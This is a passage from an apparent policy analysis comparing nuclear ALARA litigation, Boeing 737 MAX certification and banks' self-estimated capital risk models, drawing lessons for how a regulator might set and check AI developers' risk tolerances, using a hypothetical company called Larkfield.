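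A federal official told the jury that Kerr-McGee was not keeping radiation "as low as reasonably achievable", a duty known as ALARA, but other evidence suggested that the company generally obeyed the rules. Kerr-McGee argued that its compliance was irrelevant, because only the federal government could regulate nuclear safety and a $10 million punitive award amounted to regulation.

In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court rejected that argument by five votes to four. A year earlier, it had said that the federal government keeps complete control of nuclear safety. But the majority thought Congress had passed Price-Anderson on the assumption that injured people could sue under state law, and had accepted the tension between those suits and federal control of safety. Federal regulation of the plant therefore did not bar punitive damages. The case went back to the lower courts, and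 Kerr-McGee settled for $1.38 million in 1986.

### How the dose limit became a ceiling

More than 2,000 people claimed that radiation from Three Mile Island had injured them. In 1988, Congress moved their suits into federal court and kept state law in force for such cases except where it was inconsistent with federal law. The Third Circuit held in 1991 that federal law alone sets the standard of care for reactor operators. In 1995, the court had to decide which federal rule set that standard.

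One candidate was a set of limits in force in 1979, which included a maximum dose of 0.5 rem a year for anyone outside the plant (a rem measures radiation by its effect on the body) and maximum concentrations of radioactive material at the plant's boundary. The other was ALARA, under which operators should make every reasonable effort to go below those limits, taking account of technology and cost. The NRC's published numerical guides for meeting ALARA were far lower than the limits.

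The trial judge had combined the two. The Third Circuit, in an opinion by Judge Anthony Scirica, used only the limits.

| Radiation released | Trial judge | Third Circuit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below the ALARA guides | No breach | No breach |
| Between the guides and the limits | Breach if the operator did not use its best efforts | No breach |
| Above the limits | Breach | Breach |

Scirica relied partly on the NRC's regulations, which stated that the ALARA guides were not "radiation protection standards". His broader objection was to letting juries decide whether a dose was as low as reasonably achievable. Jurors would have to weigh the cost of a precaution against its benefit, essentially as they do in a negligence case. They would therefore be setting safety levels "case by case and plant by plant", a job Congress had left to the NRC. An operator acting in good faith could not know in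 advance what a jury would demand.

In the middle row, the approved limit became the most a plaintiff could demand. An operator that exposed its neighbors to 0.4 rem a year, and could have halved the dose at little cost, would not have breached its duty. If a court treated Larkfield's 1% tolerance the same way, the company would win at 0.8%, and the engineers' memo about the cheap filter would be irrelevant. Under the trial judge's approach, the family could still have used the memo.

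The ruling did help the plaintiffs in one respect. The operators admitted that concentrations at the plant's boundary had exceeded the limits, and the court held that the excess was enough to show a breach, even if nobody lived where it occurred. The plaintiffs still had to prove that they had been exposed and that the radiation had made them ill. The trial judge dismissed the claims in 1996 for lack of evidence. An appeal revived some of them for a time, but no plaintiff won at trial.

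*Silkwood* is still good law, and the two rulings are compatible, but only narrowly. The Supreme Court was deciding what a state jury may award, while the Third Circuit was deciding what an operator has to do. In practice, the Third Circuit's ruling limits what juries can award, because a jury that can't find a breach has no basis for punitive damages, however much it disapproves of the company. Another appeals court ruled similarly in a case against the utility Commonwealth Edison. The NRC (1994) described that ruling as making the agency's regulations the "sole measure" of a defendant's duty.

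The value of this arrangement to the public depends on how good the limit is. When regulators set the 0.5 rem limit in 1960, they said they would have chosen a lower one if they had thought it practical, but also that a considerably higher one would not have been too dangerous. In 1991 the NRC cut the limit to 0.1 rem, which was still twice Britain's limit and more than three times Germany's. The Third Circuit still judged the 1979 accident by the old limit, as it more or less had to. Someone exposed to 0.4 rem in 1979 would therefore have had no valid claim, even though the dose was four times the limit the NRC later set.

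### What happened to workers' doses

If approved limits stop companies from improving, reactor workers' radiation doses should stay close to the legal limit of 5 rem a year. These doses are a good test because the NRC has published them every year for decades. Workers who received a measurable dose averaged about two-thirds of a rem around 1980 and about a tenth of a rem, or 2% of the limit, in recent years.

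The total dose, which adds up every worker's dose, shows the same trend. It fell from nearly 800 person-rem per reactor in 1980 to about 200 by 1995 and below 100 in the 2010s, so it more than halved after the Third Circuit's ruling.

That is decent evidence that a ceiling in court doesn't by itself stop a company from reducing risk, though it is weakened by the fact that lawsuits were probably never the main pressure here. Injured workers generally have to claim workers' compensation instead of suing their employer. ALARA also remained in force outside court. The operators in the Three Mile Island case conceded that the NRC could still cite them for ignoring it, and the court did not change that.

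Peer review probably helped to lower doses too. After the Three Mile Island accident, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, compares their workers' doses and reports poor performers to their chief executives. Operators also had a financial reason to reduce radiation. A worker who nears the dose limit can't go back into the reactor building, so a plant with high radiation levels needs more people for the same repair and may stay shut for longer. Part of the fall in doses was a return to normal, because operators had sent large crews into radioactive areas in the early 1980s to install equipment that the NRC required after the accident.

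Nobody has cleanly separated the effects of these causes. Experts at the Pacific Northwest Laboratory expected formal radiation protection plans, including better ALARA programs, to cut workers' doses by only about 5%, according to an early NRC assessment. This forecast covered only one reform, so it is weak evidence about ALARA as a whole, but it is a reason not to give the rule all the credit.

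### Removing the duty to go lower

The government may soon provide a better test. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to adopt "science-based radiation limits" and to reconsider ALARA. The order criticized the model behind ALARA, which assumes that any dose of radiation adds some risk of cancer, in proportion to its size. Idaho National Laboratory's *Reevaluation of Radiation Protection Standards* then proposed keeping the 5 rem limit for workers and abolishing every ALARA requirement below it, on the grounds that studies had not found significant harm from doses under 10 rem received slowly. The Energy Department has already stopped using ALARA itself.

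The NRC followed on 1 July 2026 by proposing to remove ALARA from its regulations. The NRC (2026) said it would keep the existing dose limits for workers and the public. In place of ALARA, plants would follow a "graded approach" that requires more protective measures as expected doses get closer to the limit. However, Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) reports that the agency also wants to raise the dose limits for effluents, the radioactive material that plants release into air and water.

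The NRC's main complaint is that ALARA doesn't make clear when a dose is low enough. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary of the proposal, the agency believes ALARA has led to subjective enforcement and to spending that didn't meaningfully improve safety. Scirica objected in 1995 to giving juries such a vague standard, and the NRC now makes much the same objection to applying it itself.

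But the NRC has not accepted the scientific argument in the president's order. It proposes to keep the model in which every dose carries some risk, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that opposes the change, points out that this model is the basis for ALARA. If a worker's risk at 4 rem is 40 times the risk at 0.1 rem, a cheap way of avoiding the higher dose is worth having, even though both doses are legal. The NRC can still argue that plants were spending too much on tiny reductions. But that is a reason to limit what ALARA can require, perhaps with a fixed price per rem avoided, and not obviously a reason to remove it.

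NRC chairman Ho Nieh told reporters that the agency was "just removing the ambiguity" and that he didn't expect major changes at existing large reactors (McDermott 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*). That seems plausible, because those plants could keep their current programs, and peer review and the risk of expensive shutdowns would still give them reason to. Public comments closed on 31 August, and the agency had said in July that it expected to finish the rule within months.

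New reactors are different because a designer decides early how much shielding to install, and adding more after the plant is built is difficult. Without ALARA, a company could design for doses much closer to 5 rem and save money on concrete and steel. Nieh said that companies designing smaller reactors could also move faster with clearer requirements. If doses at the new plants turn out well above those at the old ones, that would suggest ALARA had done much to keep doses down. If they don't, cost and peer review were probably enough to keep them low.

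## The Boeing 737 MAX: delegated certification without immunity

Aircraft makers also face a numerical risk limit, and unlike the nuclear safety goals, it is binding. But the maker supplies the evidence, and its own employees often decide on the government's behalf whether that evidence is good enough. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX this way in March 2017. Two of the planes later crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Boeing's certificate gave it no immunity from the families' lawsuits, so the case shows how approval can fail even without a liability shield.

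### One in a billion

An airliner needs a type certificate, the FAA's approval of its design. Section 25.1309 of the agency's rules sorts failures by their consequences. A catastrophic failure, one that would prevent the plane from flying on and landing safely, must be "extremely improbable", which FAA guidance interprets as about one in a billion per flight hour. For a "major" failure, which makes the crew's job harder but leaves them able to cope, about one in 100,000 is acceptable. No single fault may cause a catastrophic failure, however unlikely the fault is.

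Whether a plane complies therefore depends largely on how the manufacturer classifies each failure. A sensor that fails once in 100,000 hours is acceptable only if pilots can easily handle the result. A manufacturer can satisfy the rule by assuming that pilots will cope, without making the plane any safer. Larkfield could similarly meet a ratified tolerance of 1% by assuming that its customers would notice an attack and stop it.

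### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

Federal law lets the FAA delegate certification work to qualified private parties. Boeing holds an organization designation authorization, under which some of its employees, called authorized representatives, decide whether parts of a design comply with the rules. They are supposed to represent the FAA, but Boeing pays them. Some AI bills would license private assessors, who would at least work for an organization separate from the developer.

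Most aviation authorities delegate certification work because it gives them access to expertise, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. The team thought extensive delegation was compatible with safety if the regulator stayed closely involved.

The FAA and Boeing divided the certification of the MAX into 93 plans. According to the Special Committee (2020), a panel of experts appointed by the transportation secretary, the FAA at first kept 58 and delegated 35. It handed over more as its confidence in the design grew. By 2016 it had delegated 87% of the certification work, including the plans that covered the flight control software later implicated in both crashes, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack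 of FAA oversight*. The MAX was also legally a variation on a 1967 design, so the FAA had to examine only what Boeing had changed and whatever those changes affected.

### What the FAA knew about MCAS

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push its nose up. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail. The plane had two sensors measuring the angle between its wings and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time.

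Boeing assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, pilots would quickly recognize the problem and stop it with a standard procedure. Federal guidance allows four seconds for this. Boeing therefore classified the failure as "major" in normal flight. But in late 2012, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and described the result as "catastrophic". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) found this result in at least six internal Boeing documents. Boeing could not find any record of having told the FAA, and no rule required it to.

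In June 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to the minutes of their meeting, calling it a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". One of the authorized representatives agreed with the plan.

In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign of MCAS that let it work at low speeds and move the stabilizer about four times as far. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who approved the removal did not learn about the redesign until after the first crash. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign and the request.

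Courthouse News reported, from a 2020 timeline by the Transportation Department's inspector general, that FAA staff involved in flight tests had heard about the changes but the engineers responsible for certification had not. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) adds that Boeing never submitted certification documents for the stronger version.

Boeing's authorized representatives had spotted the main dangers. One asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and in 2016 one raised concerns about MCAS activating repeatedly. The House committee found that Boeing did not properly address the 2016 concerns and that the representative did not pass them on to the FAA. Delegation had put capable engineers where they could find the problem, but they raised it with Boeing instead of the FAA, which they were supposed to represent.

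On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 in Indonesia. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots fought it, and all 189 people on board died.

### Fifteen more crashes

Nine days later, the FAA issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to respond. In December it estimated that if the MAX kept flying with that directive but without a software fix, there would be about 15 more fatal crashes, with more than 2,900 deaths, over the life of a fleet expected to reach 4,800 planes. The House committee gives that life as 30 years, or one crash every two years. Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives the estimate as 15.4 crashes over about 45 years, or about one every three years.

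If each plane flew 3,000 hours a year, either version implies one crash every 30 to 40 million flight hours. That rate is more than 20 times what the FAA allows for a catastrophic failure.

The FAA let the MAX keep flying. It expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019, and fewer than 400 of the planes were in service. Based on the agency's figures, the chance of a second crash before the fix arrived was only about 2 or 3% for a fleet of that size. Officials may have found this tolerable for a few months, although FAA administrator Stephen Dickson later told Congress that no number of accidents was acceptable.

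The estimate assumed that only 1 pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly. If the true figure was 1 in 10, the same method would give roughly 150 crashes over the fleet's life and a more than 20% chance of a second crash before the fix. The FAA had little basis for choosing between these two failure rates. One slow test pilot doesn't establish a failure rate, but his result should have raised doubts about 1 in 100. The Lion Air plane's previous flight should have raised them too, because MCAS also malfunctioned on that flight and the crew recovered with help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit.

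On 10 March 2019, MCAS brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had. An expert panel of the National Academies of Sciences later recommended 13 changes to how the FAA estimates such risks, but the agency refused to discuss the December 2018 analysis with the panel, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*.

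### Why a type certificate does not stop a lawsuit

The leading case on certification and lawsuits arose from the crash of a much smaller plane, which killed David Sikkelee. His widow sued Lycoming, the engine's manufacturer, over the engine's design. The trial judge ruled that the FAA's type certificate for the engine settled the design claim, because the agency issues one only after finding that a design complies with its rules.

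The Third Circuit reversed that ruling in April 2016, holding in *Sikkelee v. Precision Airmotive* that neither the Federal Aviation Act nor a type certificate "per se preempts all aircraft design and manufacturing claims". The same court had earlier treated federal dose limits as a nuclear operator's entire duty, but Congress had not shown a similar intent to take aircraft design cases away from state law. Congress also had not written a preemption clause for aircraft designs like the one for medical devices.

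Lycoming could still argue that state law conflicted with a specific federal requirement. According to Hoffman (2016), the FAA told the court that its approval should block a claim if the agency had "expressly approved the specific design aspect" in dispute, but not if it had left that choice to the manufacturer. Lycoming lost on this point too in 2018 because, LexBlog explains, it was able to change its design and could not show that the FAA would have refused permission. Larkfield would have the same difficulty with its filter.

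Boeing never fully tested this defense in the MAX litigation. In 2021 it accepted liability for compensating the families of the Ethiopian Airlines victims, and the families gave up their claims for punitive damages. Most families have settled, and juries in the remaining cases decide only how much Boeing owes. In November 2025 the first jury awarded about $28 million to the family of a United Nations consultant. By August 2026 a third jury had awarded $29 million to the family of a UN engineer, as Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash* reports.

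If compliance had been a complete defense, Boeing would have had a good case. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA reviewed its own certification of MCAS, and its draft report in February 2019 found no violation of its rules. The victims' families could have replied that the FAA had approved MCAS without important information, but a judge might have dismissed their case before they could see Boeing's files.

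The threat of lawsuits did not prevent the crashes, however, even though Boeing could afford to pay, its victims were easy to identify, and $29 million for each of the 346 deaths would come to about $10 billion. The most likely explanation is that its managers didn't believe MCAS was very dangerous, and a company won't spend money to avoid damages it doesn't expect to pay. In Shavell's model, a regulator should demand more care than the company would choose in this situation, but the FAA had accepted Boeing's assumption about pilots.

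### The criminal case and the shareholders

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about MCAS, and it agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing complied with the agreement.

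Two days before that period ended, in January 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX 9 during an Alaska Airlines flight. The department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal. The department then asked him to dismiss the charge. *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio* (Wicho, 2025) reports that the judge did so in November 2025 while making clear that he disagreed, and says Boeing has probably escaped a trial for good. The only person tried was Mark Forkner, the MAX's former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

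Investors have had less success than the families. On 20 July 2026, a federal appeals court ruled that shareholders could not sue as a class over safety statements Boeing made before the MAX 9 blowout, according to Reuters' *US appeals court decertifies Boeing class action stemming from MAX 9 blowout* (2026). A Delaware court also dismissed a suit seeking to hold Boeing's directors and officers responsible for the safety problems behind the blowout, according to Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight*.

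### Was the FAA captured?

The House committee blamed "regulatory capture". It described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favor. In a draft FAA survey, 43% of the safety staff who responded thought the agency delegated too much to industry, and 49% did not expect it to act on safety concerns. At Boeing, 39% of the authorized representatives who answered a 2016 survey reported "undue pressure". Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety at the time of the crashes, came to the job after four years at a trade group that represents Boeing.

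This evidence is good on the FAA's relationship with Boeing in general and weaker on MCAS. The committee's clearest example of managers overruling experts concerned lightning protection on a different plane, the 787, and Bahrami was not at the FAA for most of the MAX's certification. Democratic staff wrote the report, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The Special Committee, whose mandate explicitly excluded finding fault, concluded that the certification system was effective. Experts it interviewed said that treating the MAX as an entirely new design would not have made it safer.

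The evidence that the FAA lacked expertise is stronger. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the agency's Boeing office had too few specialists, that some of its engineers had little experience with key technology on the MAX, and that the FAA had very few experts on how pilots interact with machines. FAA staff knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing was testing it properly. In 2021 the Department of Transportation's inspector general also found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

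Boeing's concealment made the FAA's ignorance worse. The best evidence of concealment is Boeing's admission in the criminal case, together with the 2013 minutes and the undisclosed simulator result. Forkner's acquittal makes it harder to blame one dishonest employee. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the redesign, which suggests that some of the failure was poor communication within the agency.

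Concealment and ignorance together explain the 2017 certificate fairly well, but not the decision to keep the MAX flying after the Lion Air crash, because by then the FAA knew about the single sensor and the redesign. Bahrami told the committee's staff that these discoveries did not raise serious red flags for him, because the plane's design relied on pilots to intervene. Boeing took the same view. Perhaps the FAA had come to think about risk as Boeing did. This form of capture requires no bribe or threat and is very difficult to prove.

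### Delegation after the 2020 reform

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but changed its terms. The FAA must now approve each manufacturer's employee who acts on the agency's behalf, and managers who interfere with those employees face penalties. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of any system that moves the flight controls without a command from the pilot. Before the FAA delegates a finding of compliance for a critical design feature, it must check the assumptions about how people will react.

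The FAA had already taken back some of the certification work. When it cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020, it judged the design changes itself instead of delegating that to Boeing, according to HSToday. With those changes, MCAS compares both sensors, activates only once each time the nose rises too far, and can't overpower the pilots. The agency also stopped letting Boeing issue the certificates that each finished MAX needs before delivery.

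The new law did not prevent the 2024 blowout, which happened because workers left out the bolts that held the panel in place. That was a manufacturing failure, so it doesn't show whether the FAA had become better at reviewing designs. In late February 2024, an expert committee created by the law reported that Boeing could still retaliate against its authorized representatives, for example through their pay. The FAA nevertheless let Boeing resume issuing some of the delivery certificates in September 2025, with the company and the agency alternating weeks.

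The inspector general's website still lists two of the 14 recommendations from the 2021 audit as open. One is to update the rule on changed products, under which Boeing certified the MAX as a version of a plane from 1967.

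## Bank capital rules: supervisors' approval of banks' own risk models

The FAA accepted Boeing's optimistic assumption about how quickly pilots would react. Bank supervisors go further by approving whole models that banks use to estimate their own risks. Borrowers default often enough for researchers to compare the banks' estimates with what happened, so banking offers unusually good evidence of how accurate a company's risk estimates are when a regulatory limit depends on them.

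### From a loan to a capital requirement

A bank funds its loans partly with money from depositors and other lenders, and partly with capital, which is mainly its shareholders' money. If borrowers don't repay, the shareholders lose first, so more capital makes the bank safer for everyone else. Shareholders often prefer less capital, partly because governments insure deposits and sometimes rescue failing banks.

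The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, sets international minimum capital requirements, which countries then write into their own law. Its first accord, in 1988, required banks to hold capital of at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets. A company loan normally had a weight of 100%, so a bank needed €8 million of capital to lend companies €100 million. The requirement was the same for safe and risky companies, which gave banks a reason to lend to risky ones and charge them more interest.

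The second accord, Basel II, took effect in Germany in 2007 and let banks estimate the risk of their loans themselves. A bank builds a model that estimates each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year, and its supervisor examines and approves the model. The bank then puts the estimates into the Basel Committee's formula, which gives each loan a weight. The committee designed the formula so that a bank's losses should exceed its capital in only about one year in 1,000. This risk tolerance is public, but whether a bank meets it depends on how accurate the bank's own estimates are.

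Suppose a bank lends a total of €100 million, without collateral, to 1,000 companies, and its model gives each a 0.38% chance of default in a year. The formula produces a weight of 65%, according to Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, so the bank needs about €5.2 million of capital instead of €8 million. If the true chance is 0.49%, it should have had €5.85 million. But the model underpredicts defaults by only about one a year, which could easily be bad luck, so a supervisor who watched these loans for a year or two would have little reason to object.

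German supervisors approved models one portfolio at a time. Before approval, a bank had to use a model internally for at least three years and show that the model measured risk reasonably well. After approval, the bank could not change the model without permission or move individual loans out of the portfolio, and it had to check its estimates against actual defaults every year. The reward for approval was a lower capital requirement rather than protection from lawsuits. A frontier AI developer could hardly provide three years of data on a model that is a few months old.

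### Estimated and actual defaults

Behn and colleagues studied German loans of at least €1.5 million from 2008 to 2012. Of 1,603 banks, 45 had chosen to use their own risk models. Supervisors approved these banks' portfolios gradually, so the capital required for some loans already depended on the banks' own risk estimates, while loans in portfolios awaiting approval were still subject to the standard risk weights. The banks reported risk estimates for both groups of loans.

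| Loans from the 45 banks | Average estimated chance of default | Actual default rate | Average interest rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approved model set the capital | 1.8% | 2.6% | 8.8% |
| Still under standard weights | 2.6% | 2.2% | 7.9% |

The banks underestimated defaults where a low estimate reduced the capital they had to hold, and slightly overestimated them elsewhere. When two of these banks lent to the same company in the same year, the default estimate was 22 to 29% lower for a loan in an approved portfolio than for one in a portfolio awaiting approval. Part of that gap could be because the bank still seeking approval was more cautious while supervisors examined its model. But that caution can't explain why defaults in the approved portfolios exceeded the estimates in all five years.

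The errors were largest where they reduced required capital the most. Under the formula, a small cut in estimated risk lowers the requirement most for very safe borrowers. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks put the average chance of default at 0.06%, but 0.53% defaulted. Those banks needed €1.9 of capital for every €100 of unsecured lending, when the actual default rate implied €6.1. Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates across all the approved portfolios would have raised required capital by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

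In *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights*, Mariathasan and Merrouche (2013) studied 115 banks in 21 countries from 2004 to 2010. They found that after supervisors approved banks' own risk models, risk-weighted assets fell by about 3 percentage points from an average of 51.5% of total assets. For the average bank, this raised the reported capital ratio from 10.6% to 11.2% without any new capital. VoxEU, an economics website, reported that risk-weighted assets also fell as a share of total assets at Europe's 50 largest banking groups between 2008 and 2014, while credit risk rose in most countries.

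Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared the chances of default that 15 large banks reported to American supervisors between 2010 and 2013 for the same syndicated loans, which several banks make jointly to one borrower. One bank's estimates averaged 25% below the median for each loan, and another's averaged 69% above it. Banks with less capital tended to give lower estimates. Across whole portfolios, the gap between banks with low and high capital reached about 1 percentage point, enough to change the capital behind a typical loan by about a third. But Plosser and Santos did not compare the estimates with later defaults, so their results don't show which banks were right.

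### Other explanations for the low estimates

The recession that began in 2008 does not seem to fully explain why the approved models underestimated defaults. A model based on earlier years would underestimate defaults in a downturn even if the bank had built it in good faith. However, the same banks' estimates for loans under the standard weights remained accurate through the recession, and the approved models were still too optimistic during the recovery.

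Reported risk might also have fallen because the models were more accurate than the crude weights they replaced. Mariathasan and Merrouche tested this by looking at banks that later went bankrupt, were rescued, were taken over by the state or were forced to merge. Beforehand, reported risk rose at the banks without an approved model but not at those with one, and it fell at those with an approved model that were also short of capital. If the models were more accurate, reported risk should have risen more clearly at the banks using them. For Germany, at least, the default counts are more direct evidence against this explanation.

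A third possibility is that banks moved into safer lending, as Basel II intended. Mariathasan and Merrouche tried to allow for this by controlling for loan type, but so few banks reported the details that only 148 yearly observations remained, and the fall in reported risk was no longer statistically significant. The fall reappeared among banks short of capital, but this is only weak evidence against the safer-lending explanation. Behn and colleagues handle this better because they compare estimates for the same company.

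Plosser and Santos considered whether banks with little capital gave low risk estimates simply because they were optimistic or bad at modeling. Bad modeling should produce errors in both directions, not consistently low estimates. To separate optimism from the effect of capital, they compared each bank with itself over time and found that its estimates were lower, relative to other banks', when its capital ratio was lower. The link between low capital and low estimates was stronger for private companies, about which outsiders know less.

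But some disagreement between banks is probably honest. *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (2013), a Federal Reserve study by Simon Firestone and Marcelo Rezende, found large differences in nine banks' default estimates, but only a few banks' estimates were consistently high or consistently low. *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, attributes disagreement over the same loan to differences in models and private information as well as to incentives.

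The incentive explanation has a weakness too, because it can fit contrasting results and is therefore harder to disprove. Behn and colleagues found the worst underestimates of risk among the safest borrowers, where a small cut in the estimate saves the most capital. Plosser and Santos found that the link between low capital and low risk estimates was strongest among risky borrowers, where a bank needs a bigger cut to save the same amount. Both studies treat their result as evidence that banks were responding to the capital formula. Both patterns could be real, since the studies measure different things.

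Low estimates could arise without anyone intending them. Every model is too optimistic about some companies, and a bank will tend to win those companies' business because it offers them the best terms. Behn and colleagues can't rule this out. They think the banks knew their estimates were too low, because the banks charged more interest on loans under approved models, as the table above shows. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive. Interest rates depend on more than risk, and the researchers had to infer the rates, which they could do for fewer than 12,000 yearly observations. It makes little difference to depositors whether the banks knew, because the bank has too little capital either way.

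The approved models fairly clearly understated risk in Germany, and incentives were probably part of the reason. It is much less certain how much of the understatement was deliberate.

### How an approved model drifts

Banks with approved models underestimated risk mostly on new loans. When a portfolio moved to the new system, the estimates for existing customers hardly changed. Behn and colleagues compared loans made in the year after the 2007 reform with loans made in the year before it, all in portfolios with approved models. By 2009, banks had underestimated risk on the newer loans by 0.8 percentage points more than on the older ones, and by 2010 the gap was a full point. Loans under the standard weights showed no such difference.

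Banks needed permission to change the model, but its inputs included matters of judgment, such as the quality of a company's management. A loan officer could therefore lower the risk estimate by leaving out some bad news, without changing the model. Supervisors had approved the model based on its record with older loans, made when a low estimate saved no capital. Once low estimates did save capital, that record was no longer a good guide. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Behn and colleagues doubt that models written by supervisors would avoid the problem.

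They also considered whether banks had captured their supervisors, and said they had no evidence of it. The supervisors had hundreds of models to check, looked at them one at a time, and did not see the interest rates. Mariathasan and Merrouche found that reported risk fell further after approval in countries where more banks used their own models, and less where outside auditors faced stricter rules, including duties to report misconduct. This seems to fit overworked supervisors better than captured ones, although large banks did benefit.

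Only large German banks could afford the new system, and those that adopted it increased their lending by about 9% relative to the rest. This is some evidence for Justice Thomas's suggestion in *Durnell*, which he made without data, that demanding regulation favors large companies.

### The 72.5% floor

The Basel Committee responded in December 2017 with limits on modeling, as part of its Basel III reforms. In 2016 it had proposed abolishing models for some loans, such as those to financial institutions. The final version still let banks estimate how likely these borrowers were to default, but not how much the bank would lose in a default. The committee also raised the minimum default estimate for a company from 0.03% to 0.05%. The higher minimum would have had little effect on the safest quarter of German loans, where the average estimate was already 0.06% and the actual default rate was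 nearly nine times higher.

The output floor matters more. It prevents a bank's total risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of what the standard weights would give, whatever its models produce. If the €100 million of company loans in the earlier example were the bank's whole business, and their standard weight were still 100%, the bank would need at least €5.8 million of capital. By coincidence, that is almost exactly what the correct estimate would have required.

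Once a bank reaches the floor, it gains nothing by lowering its risk estimates further. Making safer loans also no longer reduces its capital requirement, which restores some of the old incentive to choose riskier borrowers.

Countries have been slow to adopt the floor. The European Union began applying it in January 2025 at 50%, with scheduled increases to 55% in 2026 and 72.5% in 2030. Britain's regulator announced in January 2025 that it would delay its version until January 2027.

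The United States already has a stricter floor, because a 2010 law prevents a large bank's requirement from falling below what the generally applicable weights produce. American regulators are still working on the rest of Basel III. In March 2026 they replaced a disputed 2023 proposal with a new one (R Street Institute, *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update*, 2026). The new version would reduce banks' capital burden (Koyluoglu, *Looser Basel capital rules don't mean a windfall for bank shareholders*, 2026). Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected a final vote by the end of the year (Schroeder, *Bowman*, 2026). Industry groups want the rules to start no earlier than 2028 (Wolak, *Banking, housing finance groups urge Basel III capital rule changes*, 2026).

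Supervisors have also re-examined models they had already approved. In 2017 the European Central Bank began a review that involved more than 200 on-site examinations and about 100 staff. An AI agency would probably need a similar effort for far fewer companies, because AI models change much faster than banks' risk models.

### Staying under 1% on paper

Suppose an agency ratifies Larkfield's 1% tolerance and approves its method for estimating the risk. The method multiplies three numbers: how many serious attacks criminals will attempt in a year, the chance that the model gives them decisive help, and the chance that the safeguards fail. All three involve judgment. Larkfield's next model has a true risk of 1.5%, but its staff set each number 20% too low, so the estimate is 0.77% and Larkfield releases the model. It has not falsified a test or departed from the approved method, and the public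 limit is still 1%.

Larkfield has less reason than a bank to keep lowering its estimate. Every reduction saves a bank some capital, whereas Larkfield only needs to stay under 1%. The pressure would come when a new model was close to the limit, much as it seems to have been strongest at banks short of capital. The agency would also most need an accurate estimate then. If approval also brought immunity from lawsuits, an estimate just under 1% would be worth even more to the company.

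The main difference from banking is that AI catastrophes, unlike loan defaults, can't be counted in time to be useful. This makes a developer's own risk estimate a worse basis for a public limit than a bank's. Behn and colleagues had nearly 300,000 yearly observations of loans. If Larkfield's true risk of a billion-dollar attack were 1% a year, there would be a 90% chance of no such attack in a decade. At 3% a year, the chance would still be 74%. The agency would therefore learn very little from ten years without an attack about whether Larkfield was within its limit or at three times it.

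Banking is more like AI than this suggests, because nobody can check the target of one year in 1,000 by counting bank failures either. Supervisors can only check one input, how often borrowers default. An AI agency could likewise count how often safeguards fail, but it would need a quantitative risk model to estimate the chance of a catastrophe from those failures, and it could not use the counts to test that estimate.

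The agency could borrow some of the researchers' methods. It could have several independent teams estimate the risk of the same model, as the banks in a syndicate do for the same borrower. It could also compare the risk figure Larkfield submits with the one Larkfield uses for its own decisions, such as how much insurance to buy, since a company has less reason to distort a figure it relies on itself.

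A floor on risk estimates might help too. The agency would assign a standard risk figure to every model above a certain level of capability, and a developer's own estimate could lower that figure only by a limited amount. But the standard risk weights for bank loans draw on long experience of borrowers failing to repay. An AI agency would have to choose its standard figure largely by judgment, and Larkfield would no doubt try to influence the choice.

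## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

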